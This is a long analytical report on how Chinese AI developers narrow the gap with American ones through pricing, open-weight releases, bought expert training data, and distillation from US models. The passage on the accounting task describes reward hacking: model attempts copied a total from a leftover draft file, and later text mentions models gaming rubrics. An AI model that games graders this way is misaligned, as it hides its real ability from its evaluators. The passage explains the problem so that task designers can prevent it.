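In January the two models had the same score on the index. By late October OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol for the same price as K3.1 Pro, and Sol scored nine points higher on version 5 of the index. Moonshot still undercut OpenAI's most expensive model, Astra, which cost five times as much. But if Chinese developers had a large structural cost advantage, OpenAI would find it hard to match their prices with a better model. OpenAI might be selling Sol at a loss, though nothing in the prices suggests that it is.

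K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2.6, but Moonshot charged 3.75 times as much for its output. Three months later, the company offered K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3, for a third less. Moonshot may have learned to run the model more cheaply. It may also have charged what customers would pay in July, then lowered the price because OpenAI had lowered its own.

Gordon writes that Chinese companies accept thinner margins to win market share. That may be true of some of them, but Moonshot had little reason to sell K3 cheaply at launch. Within days it had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them. A company that is turning customers away gains nothing from a price below cost. (DeepSeek, which charges far less than Moonshot, sets prices that repay its servers in ten months, by Liang's account.)

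Costs may be lower in China. Electricity is cheaper there than in many parts of the US, and Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut data centres' power bills by up to half. That subsidy probably has a modest effect, since data centres in those regions were only 20% to 30% full. George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Gordon that the price of one Nvidia chip would buy ten Chinese ones. Whether that makes a token cheaper is unclear without knowing how much work each Chinese chip does.

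As with DeepSeek's models, competition from other hosts limits the price. Those hosts pay for chips and energy but not for the research behind the model, as Ameya Kanitkar of the measurement firm Larridin pointed out to Gordon. Competition limits K3's price less than it limits the prices of smaller models, because K3 needs more hardware. At 8 bits per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, the entire memory of 35 H100 chips, and serving users takes additional memory. Moonshot also released the weights of K3.1 Pro under its own licence, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page shows. Until then, only Moonshot had the model.

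Moonshot seems to have priced K3 mainly against its American rivals, which is roughly what one would expect of a company whose product had become good enough to compete with theirs.

### Does open release make the models better?

Luong's paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes two feedback loops in which releasing open models leads to better ones. In the first, Chinese developers release their weights, people download and adapt them, developers build on each other's work, and the better models that result attract more users. In the second, factories and robots use small models adapted from the open ones, their use produces data that can't be collected from the web, and that data improves the models. Luong argues that US chip controls do little about the second loop, since small models don't need the best chips.

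If the claim is right, openness would do more than help latecomers catch up, because the benefits would grow as more people used the models.

There is strong evidence that Chinese models are being adopted. They overtook American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in August 2025. Seven of the ten most downloaded models late that year were Chinese, and developers had published more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen. Usage has also grown. Taboga estimates that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, the share of tokens handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Gordon reports that Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens US companies used there in one week of July.

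Traffic to American developers' models on OpenRouter still nearly tripled over those six months, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Luong also acknowledges that Chinese models' popularity with developers hadn't clearly carried over to finished products. ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025, compared with 451 million for DeepSeek. Among coding assistants, GitHub Copilot had 304 million and the leading Chinese product fewer than 2 million.

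The first loop is weakest at the step from use to improvement. When a company runs an open model on its own servers or through an American host, the developer doesn't see the users' requests, their corrections or the points where the model failed. Airbnb, for example, told Gordon that it runs its Chinese models through approved providers in the US. Taboga lists this kind of usage information among the things a provider gets only by serving customers itself.

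The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, and programmers who used Composer 2 produced a record of what worked and what didn't. Taboga counts Cursor's data on developers among the assets of xAI, an American competitor of Moonshot that gained the data through an acquisition.

People who use open models help the developers by publishing their adaptations, reporting faults and getting the models running on new chips. Chinese companies also save on pre-training by starting from each other's weights, as ByteDance did when it built a popular video-captioning model on Qwen. But this help is available to everyone, including American companies, which can download the same 100,000 versions of Qwen as Alibaba can.

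A developer has to serve users to get data from them. Moonshot does this through its own apps and its paid service for programmers, but it couldn't take all the new customers K3 attracted. A shortage of chips therefore limits the data a developer gets from users, even when its model is good. A developer also learns little from easy tasks about where its model fails on hard ones, and DoorDash's technology chief said the company gives Kimi "lower-level work". Gradient Flow and Zhang Chi both think this kind of feedback favours American developers, whose models get more of the serious work.

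There is less evidence for the second loop. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong, where AI trained on camera footage cut repair rates by 20%. That helps the factory, but it is far from improving a general model like Kimi or Qwen. The footage belongs to the factory, China's data law limits sharing, and Zhipu's Tang Jie has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The loop could still matter for robots and industrial inspection, because such data may be scarce outside China.

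Openness may help latecomers most by making them known. Taboga regards the American companies' large customer bases as a first-mover advantage, since customers have set up their tools and records around one provider and find it costly to switch. A newcomer that gives its model away gets people to try it without having to win them over one by one. American companies can do the same, and OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have all released open-weight models. China may also restrict open releases. Grace and Graylin write in *Virtual Fireside* that China's commerce ministry has been asking companies about limits on foreign downloads of advanced models. They describe an unresolved dispute between officials who want adoption and officials who want security.

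### How investors reacted

Taboga's October 2026 study compares stock market moves after DeepSeek's R1 and after Kimi K3. Markets overall fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most.

| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
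| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |

Taboga argues that investors learned different things from the two releases. R1 came with claims of very low training costs, and its output cost less than a twentieth of what OpenAI charged for its reasoning model, so investors worried that AI would need fewer chips. K3 had an ordinary price and came with no claim of low training costs. Investors saw one more company selling a very good model, which was worst for companies that sold similar models and little else. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models, but they have cloud services, apps and customers to make money from, and their shares hardly moved.

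This is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Taboga doesn't adjust the figures for other news, which in July included company results, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Zhipu's shares had also risen more than 1,100% since its listing, according to Gordon, which left room for a large drop.

If Taboga is right, open release makes it hard for a developer to keep what it gains. Zhipu had the leading open-weight model in June, but Moonshot overtook it a month later, and anyone using Zhipu's weights was free to switch.

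## Buying expert training data from American vendors

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, but not the tasks and grading rules Moonshot used to train it. Liang told DeepSeek's investors that such data was the main gap with American developers in post-training. Several American companies that produce expert data for OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to Chinese developers, so a late starter may be able to buy some of what the leaders had to work out for themselves.

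### From labels to expert work

Data annotation used to be mostly quick, cheap judgments. Workers tagged pictures and text, and later picked the better of two chatbot replies. *Feeding the machine*, an article about these workers, calls those picks a crude signal. Models trained this way learned to sound clever but stayed too unreliable for much real work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such automatic check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like.

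The professionals' work takes several forms. A written solution is an expert's full answer to a question, like the bug repair in the first section. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points attached, that another model can use to grade answers with no single correct form. A reinforcement-learning environment can imitate anything from one program to a whole workplace, and each task in it has an instruction and a grader.

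| | Who makes it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Written solution or rubric | A professional in the field, then a reviewer | Several hours of work, at roughly $30 to $200 an hour |
| Task with a grader | An expert and often an engineer | $200 to $2,000, and rarely as much as $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | Engineers | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a product like Slack | Engineers, with people who know the product | About $300,000 |

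The prices for tasks and environments come from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. They took the price of a simple website copy from the research firm SemiAnalysis. One copied program can hold hundreds of tasks, which lowers the cost per task.

For one set of tests, Mercor, a San Francisco vendor, had 256 professionals spend five to ten days each building imaginary firms with their own files and tools (Dagher, 2026, *America Must Protect Its Training Data*). They included former bankers and management consultants and had nearly 13 years' experience on average. At $100 an hour, their pay alone would come to between $1 million and $2 million. Developers hire companies' former employees partly because the companies won't hand over data that would help automate their business, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t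 share*.

### One task: a supplier's invoices

Suppose a developer finds that its model is bad at office accounting and orders 500 tasks from a vendor. The developer asks for realistic files, one correct figure per task, and problems that current models usually get wrong.

An accountant invents a company that buys pumps at $40 each. The contract takes 10% off every pump bought in a quarter if the company orders more than 1,000. The folder contains invoices for 400, 350 and 450 pumps, all at full price. It also contains a second copy of the 350-pump invoice under a different number, which the company has paid as well. The model has to work out what the supplier owes and write a letter asking for it.

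The company really bought 1,200 pumps, so it should have paid $36 for each. The refund is

1,200 × $4 + 350 × $40 = $18,800.

A model that doesn't read the contract will find only the $14,000 duplicate. One that mistakes the duplicate for a real order will get a different wrong answer.

The accountant writes a solution, made up of the calculation and the letter, and then a rubric. The rubric gives five points for a correct total, two for spotting the duplicate, two for citing the discount clause, and one for a letter the supplier could act on. Changing any of the company's records reduces the score to zero. An engineer puts the folder into a simulated office with a spreadsheet program and email, and adds a script that checks the total. Another model will grade the letter.

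To test the task, a second accountant solves it without seeing the answer, to make sure it can be done, and a model tries it 64 times. Suppose 20 attempts get full marks, but a reviewer finds that 18 of them copied the total from a draft that the first accountant had left in the folder. This is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed considered resistance to it the most important sign of quality. After the engineer deletes the draft, two of 64 attempts succeed, which is about the 3% that buyers like to see in a hard task. A model learns by comparing its successes with its failures, so it learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes.

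If the first accountant spends six hours and the second two, both at $80 an hour, and the engineer spends two hours at $100 an hour, the work costs $840. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and a vendor that did the same would charge $1,260. Training on the task would cost more, since Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates the compute at around $2,400 per task. At these prices, a developer that got the task for free would still pay about two thirds of the combined cost.

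### Half a billion dollars a year

On 5 August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend roughly $500 million a year with American data companies. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs derived this estimate from market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to *The $500M Side Door*, Roko's Basilisk's newsletter account of the Forbes investigation. The figure covers more than environments, for which there is no separate estimate, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

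The evidence varies by vendor. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers and has hired a manager for the region. AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Forbes reported that Surge AI's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had travelled to China to meet developers' executives, which shows that Surge wanted the business but not how much it got. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) lists Turing among four suppliers but gives no sum for it.

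SemiAnalysis is a second source on Surge. In its article *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) argued that reinforcement learning was behind the major recent gains in capability. Dagher quotes the firm as writing that month that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Zhipu, and that these "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. SemiAnalysis follows the industry closely, but this is its own judgment, and neither developer has published what its models would have scored without the purchases.

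The known amounts fall well short of $500 million. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and had reached an annual pace of $2 billion by June, according to company documents summarized by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. At that pace, 2% is $40 million a year. AfterQuery's $50 million brings the total to $90 million. Surge, Turing and smaller vendors would have to account for the other $410 million. Surge's revenue was about $1.2 billion in 2024, so it could be selling that much to China, but it has published nothing that would confirm this or rule it out.

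A Chinese estimate also gives some reason to doubt the $500 million figure. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's core budget for high-end data at between 1 and 2 billion yuan, or about $150 million to $300 million. If that budget includes purchases abroad, $500 million is too high unless much of it goes to simpler data. If it covers only Chinese suppliers, the two figures are compatible.

Even a Chinese total of $500 million would be small by American standards. At June's pace, Mercor earns about $1.8 billion a year from companies that build foundation models, or about 91% of its revenue. Adding Surge's 2024 revenue gives about $3 billion, six times the Chinese total, and that covers only two vendors, with an old figure for Surge. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments alone in the following year. The six Chinese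 developers would average $83 million each, though ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can afford far more than a company the size of MiniMax.

The vendors haven't denied the trade, which is legal. Mercor declined to comment to Forbes, while AfterQuery and Surge said they don't disclose their customers. None of the four answered the New York Post. King reported there that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wanted them to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticized Mercor in public, and that its chief executive rejected the charge that it was helping Chinese companies copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Scale AI had walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds. Mercor evidently expects its Chinese sales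 to grow. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that it plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers.

### Buying the same data two months later

According to one account, an American developer pays about $10 million for a dataset that is exclusive to it for one or two months, after which Chinese developers buy part of the dataset for $1 million to $2 million. The account is unattributed, so it is weak evidence of what is normal.

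Vendors would have a good reason to resell data. If a vendor pays contractors two thirds of the $10 million, it keeps about $3.3 million. Reselling part of the finished dataset for $1.5 million would take almost no new work and raise that margin by nearly half. Roko's Basilisk also reports that resold datasets bring the highest margins in the business, and that Chinese developers are the most eager buyers. But the newsletter describes two practices that are easy to confuse. A vendor may resell data it built for a particular American developer, which could pass on that developer's ideas quite directly. Or it may use the experts and software from that project to make a standard package for several buyers, which passes on mostly the vendor's own experience.

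A Chinese developer paying $1.5 million seems to save 85%. However, it gets only part of the data, and the American price includes a premium for exclusivity. Barber and Denain were told by two founders that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. A fair comparison is with the price of the same part in a shared sale:

shared price = $10 million × share of the data ÷ exclusivity premium.

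The saving at $1.5 million is then:

| Share of the data bought | No premium | Exclusivity doubles the price | Exclusivity costs 4.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 85% | 70% | 32% |
| Half | 70% | 40% | −35% |
| A quarter | 40% | −20% | −170% |

A negative number means the late buyer overpaid. One or two months of exclusivity should add less to the price than permanent exclusivity, so the middle column is perhaps the most realistic, but that is a guess. The answer depends almost entirely on how much of the data Chinese developers buy, which the account doesn't specify.

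Much of any saving comes from sharing the data, and an American company willing to share could pay the low price too. The advantage of buying later is that the first buyer has already done the design work. It had to find out where its model was weak, describe the missing skill and reject bad early versions. A wait of one or two months is short compared with the lags of six months to two years that Liang mentioned.

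Second-hand tasks may also be too hard for the buyer's model. If a vendor adjusts the difficulty until the leader's model succeeds 3% of the time, a weaker model may fail all 64 of its attempts and learn nothing from them. The buyer can still train its model to imitate the written solutions. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. They would then get less out of the same data than the company that ordered it.

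### What Chinese developers make for themselves

According to *The data industry is still immature*, Chinese developers have mostly built their own environments because they found the data on sale rather poor. Researchers, including those at DeepSeek, make many of the tasks by hand, and ByteDance and Alibaba have annotation teams to help them. This matches what Nathan Lambert heard on his visits in the spring. Dagher quotes him as being struck that there was "almost no data industry" like the American one.

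Job advertisements give some idea of the skills the companies have for this. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), written for Epoch AI, covers vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. All except MiniMax were hiring for coding or coding agents. DeepSeek, for example, wanted an engineer for its "agent harness", the software through which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks. People who can build that can probably also build a coding environment. But Wu and colleagues sorted the vacancies by product area and didn't count annotation jobs, so their study doesn't show how much training data the companies produce in-house.

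In the job advertisements studied, Chinese developers asked for much less experience than American ones, an average of 1.6 years compared with 5.5. Part of the gap arises because advertisements that stated no requirement were counted as zero. Among those that gave a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. Young engineers can write good coding and mathematics tasks, but they are less likely to know how a supplier hides an overcharge than Mercor's professionals, who had worked for nearly 13 years. One would therefore expect Chinese developers to make their own coding tasks and buy data on other professions. Tencent's requests at a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer only partly fit this pattern, since it wanted data on finance but also on cybersecurity and self-improving AI.

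Lambert's description was going out of date by the autumn. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reported that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was raising about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba leading the round and Tencent taking part. UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, had worked on training and training data for Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba and ByteDance also run platforms, Siriser and Xpert, that pay teachers, architects and other professionals by the task, according to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

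The Chinese state also supports domestic annotation. In June, China's National Data Administration called for experts to take a larger part in the work. ARI (2025), an American policy group, had earlier reported that annotation companies in China could often get cheap loans and offices. It added that the government can require Chinese AI companies to use data processed in mainland China, which would favour domestic suppliers regardless of quality.

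One founder told Barber and Denain that American developers are bringing more of this work in-house too. Doing so lets them avoid paying the vendor's margin and telling an outsider what they plan to train next.

### Is it a shortage of money or of experts?

Money alone doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in June, enough to pay for almost 90 years of the average Chinese developer's supposed purchases from American vendors. Liang told investors that more money wouldn't speed up annotation. A smaller company such as MiniMax has less choice, but even it spends much more on compute than on data.

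Experts aren't obviously scarce either. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the American developer Zyphra, argues that China has plenty of people who could match the work American vendors sell. It suggests that Chinese developers use other models' outputs instead because these are vastly cheaper and people are slow and annoying to manage. The essay acknowledges limited knowledge of China's data industry, but a founder who builds environments also told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard".

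Chinese experts also cost little to hire. Siriser and Xpert pay 100 to 500 yuan ($15 to $74) for a task that can take hours, while an advertisement that led one former journalist to Mercor's website offered copywriting work at $45 an hour or more. The lower pay looks like a lasting Chinese cost advantage and seems to contradict Liang's statement that high-end annotation costs the same in both countries.

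The two are easier to reconcile if Liang meant the price developers pay for finished data. In China, a record of how a real user worked sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440), and a complex office job with every step recorded can sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). Those prices are within or close to the American range of $200 to $2,000 per task. The products aren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that low pay for experts doesn't lead to equally low prices for good data, probably because much of the cost is in turning their work into something a developer can use.

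### The shortage of Chinese material

Tang Jie complained that China's own data is scattered. American vendors can't do much about that, because their specialists know American banks and law firms. Language alone is no obstacle with the pump invoices, because a translator could translate them in an afternoon and the arithmetic would stay the same.

A task about Chinese tax or court procedure has to come from someone who knows those systems.

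How much a shortage of Chinese text matters depends on a developer's customers. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad. Zhipu earned less than 10% of its revenue abroad and seeks business from Chinese government bodies and state-owned companies, so it needs Chinese material much more. But the gap with American models that Liang and others worry about is largest in long coding and office tasks. Code is much the same in both countries, so a shortage of Chinese text can't explain much of that gap.

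### Checking the work

Quality control is a better candidate. 虎嗅网 describes a 5-million-yuan order that was subcontracted repeatedly, until the people doing the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the data was done carefully and the rest was filler. Some suppliers also put experts' names on data that a model had written.

Chinese developers have responded by testing what they buy. They can train a small model with a vendor's data and an identical one without it, then compare the two. They blacklist vendors whose data doesn't help. But each test uses compute, so a developer short of it can check fewer purchases and has more trouble learning what good data looks like.

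American data has faults too. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained that vendors sell buggy copies of websites that are useless for training, and a founder said the industry's main bottleneck was maintaining quality while growing. American vendors have had longer to work on quality. 虎嗅网 puts the Chinese data boom six months to a year behind Silicon Valley's, which is roughly consistent with Liang's remark in May that Chinese developers had been serious about annotation for only about half a year.

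### Knowing what to order

If vendors can supply both the experts and the checking, a rich developer might be able to solve the problem by paying them. Dagher doubts this is possible without the leading American vendors. Developers run experiments, find what their models still can't do and return to their vendors with more precise orders. Years of this have taught a few vendors things that newcomers don't know. Dagher cites an industry count in which four US companies have more than 75% of the market. He has reason to stress how hard these vendors are to replace, because he wants the US government to ban their sales to Chinese developers. But the people Barber and Denain interviewed describe a similar skill. They thought the best task designers had made widely used benchmarks, or had spent so much time with the leading models that they knew exactly where these failed.

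That skill depends more on practice than on credentials, and Chinese researchers, many of whom build software with Claude, are getting that practice. People also take the skill with them when they change jobs, as Li Kuan did when leaving Qwen to start UniPat. The contractors take little of it with them. The journalist at Mercor, for example, never learned which developer her questions were for or why it wanted them.

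Meta invested in Scale AI at a valuation of over $29 billion, but its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. This one case suggests that money is not enough to catch up, though Meta may be behind for other reasons.

Buying standard data packages probably gets a follower most of the way on skills that the leaders have already trained for, because the packages contain data that another customer decided to order. It helps less with skills that nobody has yet described. In the toy model from the first section, buying packages raises *s*, the rate of borrowing, but doesn't change *i*, the follower's own inventions.

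The US could take this advantage away. Dagher proposes extending a Justice Department rule that already restricts sales of Americans' personal data to China. Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that such limits would hurt American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest companies could pay for their own networks of experts. Chinese developers would lose the packages and the vendors' experience, but they could still hire domestic experts for a few hundred yuan a task. They might also find suppliers in other countries. The Australian company Appen serves Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*.

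## Training on the outputs of US models

A Chinese developer can pay a professional a few hundred yuan to write a worked solution to an accounting problem, or get one from a leading American model for well under a dollar. Training on the model's answers is called distillation, and it depends more directly than any other saving on another developer being ahead. Anthropic and three US federal agencies accuse most of the leading Chinese developers of distilling American models covertly and on a huge scale. It is much harder to say how much distillation has improved their models.

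### From a prompt to a training example

To use distillation to teach a model tasks like the pump invoices in the previous section, where the supplier owed $18,800, a developer first needs prompts, such as thousands of folders of contracts and invoices. It sends each folder to a stronger model (the teacher), perhaps several times, and saves the replies. A script can then discard every reply with the wrong total, and other checks remove duplicates and places where the teacher gives its own name. The developer then trains its own model (the student) to predict the remaining replies token by token, as it would with solutions written by accountants. This last stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

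The teacher's reasoning is usually more useful for training than its answer. A student trained only on the answer "$18,800" learns little about how to spot an invoice entered twice, while a record of the teacher comparing the invoices one by one shows it how. American developers therefore hide or summarize their models' reasoning.

Distillation originally referred only to a method from 2015, in which a student model learned the probability that a teacher model gave to each possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that companies selling access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so a rival can only train on the text those models produce.

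A developer can also use a stronger model without imitating it. The student model might write 64 refund letters, and the teacher model might score them against a rubric, with the scores guiding reinforcement learning. Or the teacher might write a new task about an invented supplier with a different trick in its contract, along with the solution and the checking script.

| Use of the stronger model | Human work it can replace | Work that remains |
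|---|---|---|
| Answers to imitate | Writing solutions | Finding good prompts, catching errors that a script misses |
| Grading | Comparing outputs, scoring them against a rubric | Writing the rubric, noticing when the student games it |
| Making tasks | Much of the expert's and engineer's work | Knowing which skill is missing, checking that tasks are realistic |

The last column is close to what Liang and the American data vendors described as the hard part of annotation. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI agrees, writing in *How distillation is used today* that getting the prompts is now often harder than getting good answers to them.

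### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this kind of training anywhere. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

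Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime and, again, MiniMax. It gave totals for the other five, and most were far larger than the February totals.

| Company | Exchanges | Period | What the company used Claude for, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | To February 2026 | Reasoning, grading with rubrics, answers that would pass censorship |
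| Moonshot | 3.4 million | To February | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | To February | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days, March–April | Answers to imitate, rebuilding coding environments, judging |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days, June–July | Reasoning, cleaning and scoring data, writing tasks and tests |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning, replies to its own customers |
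| Moonshot | 23 million | May–July | Reasoning, replies to its own customers |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May–July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This is quite an efficient way to distill a model, because the customers supply realistic prompts for free. It also means that some people who were impressed by Kimi that summer were using Claude, though tests run on the downloaded weights aren't affected.

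Only Anthropic can see its logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports chip export controls, and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. But its account is fairly specific. It says it traced some of the February traffic to individual DeepSeek researchers, and that Moonshot's traffic matched the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that month, as Lawfare noted, and Google described one that used 100,000 queries to Gemini.

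On 8 September the US government made its own accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of how such companies develop AI. The agencies said the companies had taken data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory also lists the models each company targeted. For Zhipu, these were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, from which it had taken billions of tokens by mid-2026, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

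Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 a month later, while GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 later that year, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't support the agencies' claim either. It says that Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Opus, a different Claude model, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or Mythos.

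### The replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't answered Anthropic's February accusation when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims in the US advisory "legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The same article notes that none of the published figures measure how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole.

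Kevin Xu's spring visits included the three companies accused in February. In June, he wrote in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that distillation is a shortcut for independent companies desperate for good data. He thought labs inside large internet companies needed it much less because they could draw on data from the parent company's other businesses, and he noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of them distilling. Three months later, Anthropic attributed by far the largest campaign to Alibaba, so having data from a large shopping business evidently doesn't remove the temptation to distill. Shopping records probably don't teach a model much about software engineering.

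Lambert accepts that distillation happens, and makes models with synthetic data himself, but he argues that people overstate its effect. In February he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and thought they were probably the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about. He took the larger totals more seriously but still didn't consider them crucial. Outputs from a good teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, and working out which ones help is itself a research problem.

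Lambert's main argument is about reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much more of a model's final performance than it used to. At this stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, not a teacher model's, and producing them takes most of the compute. Lambert also doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models as graders here, since that would be messy and too expensive. In his account, distillation mostly gives a model its first examples of a new skill, and a long process of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning follows.

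DeepSeek's staffing gives some evidence that Claude's answers are not an adequate substitute for human annotation. Liang described half of the core researchers labelling data, which would be very odd if Claude's answers were good enough.

### Is 151 million exchanges a lot?

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which makes the February total 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens of SFT data, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. By this measure, the three companies together had collected enough for one or two large SFT datasets, and MiniMax had collected most of the data.

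The September figures are of a different order. On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges alone contain

151 million × 10,000 to 25,000 = 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens,

or 75 to 190 times Olmo 3's dataset. DeepSeek, whose contribution Lambert had dismissed in February, exchanged about 80 times as much with Claude in two weeks of July. His argument from small numbers no longer works, though his argument about reinforcement learning still does.

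But the number of training examples may be much smaller than the number of exchanges. In agentic work, each turn is an exchange, and Kimi K3 took an average of 83 turns on the long office projects described earlier. If Alibaba's tasks were that long, its 151 million exchanges would be about 1.8 million tasks, not far from the roughly one million prompts that Lambert says an SFT dataset usually has. Many exchanges also served other purposes. Most of Zhipu's were for cleaning data it had already collected, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software. Alibaba's total could therefore represent anything from one large SFT dataset to far more data than a single model could use.

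A dataset of a million answers and 20 billion tokens would cost $400,000, or 40 cents an answer, at the $20 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. Paying accountants $80 an hour to spend six hours on each answer would cost $480 million. No developer would order a million answers from accountants, but the more than thousandfold difference explains why a company with plenty of money might still distil. Lambert adds that Chinese developers often can't buy enough chips to generate such data themselves, so distillation is also a way to rent compute.

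### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek ran a direct comparison and published it with R1 in January 2025. It started twice from the same Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. The other had no reinforcement learning and simply imitated about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that DeepSeek had generated with its own larger model. The scores are percentages:

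| Test | Own reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher every time and took far less compute. A small model may never find through its own attempts a good approach that it could learn from a larger model's outputs. But the distilled model scored lower than its teacher on every test, and the teacher first had to be trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

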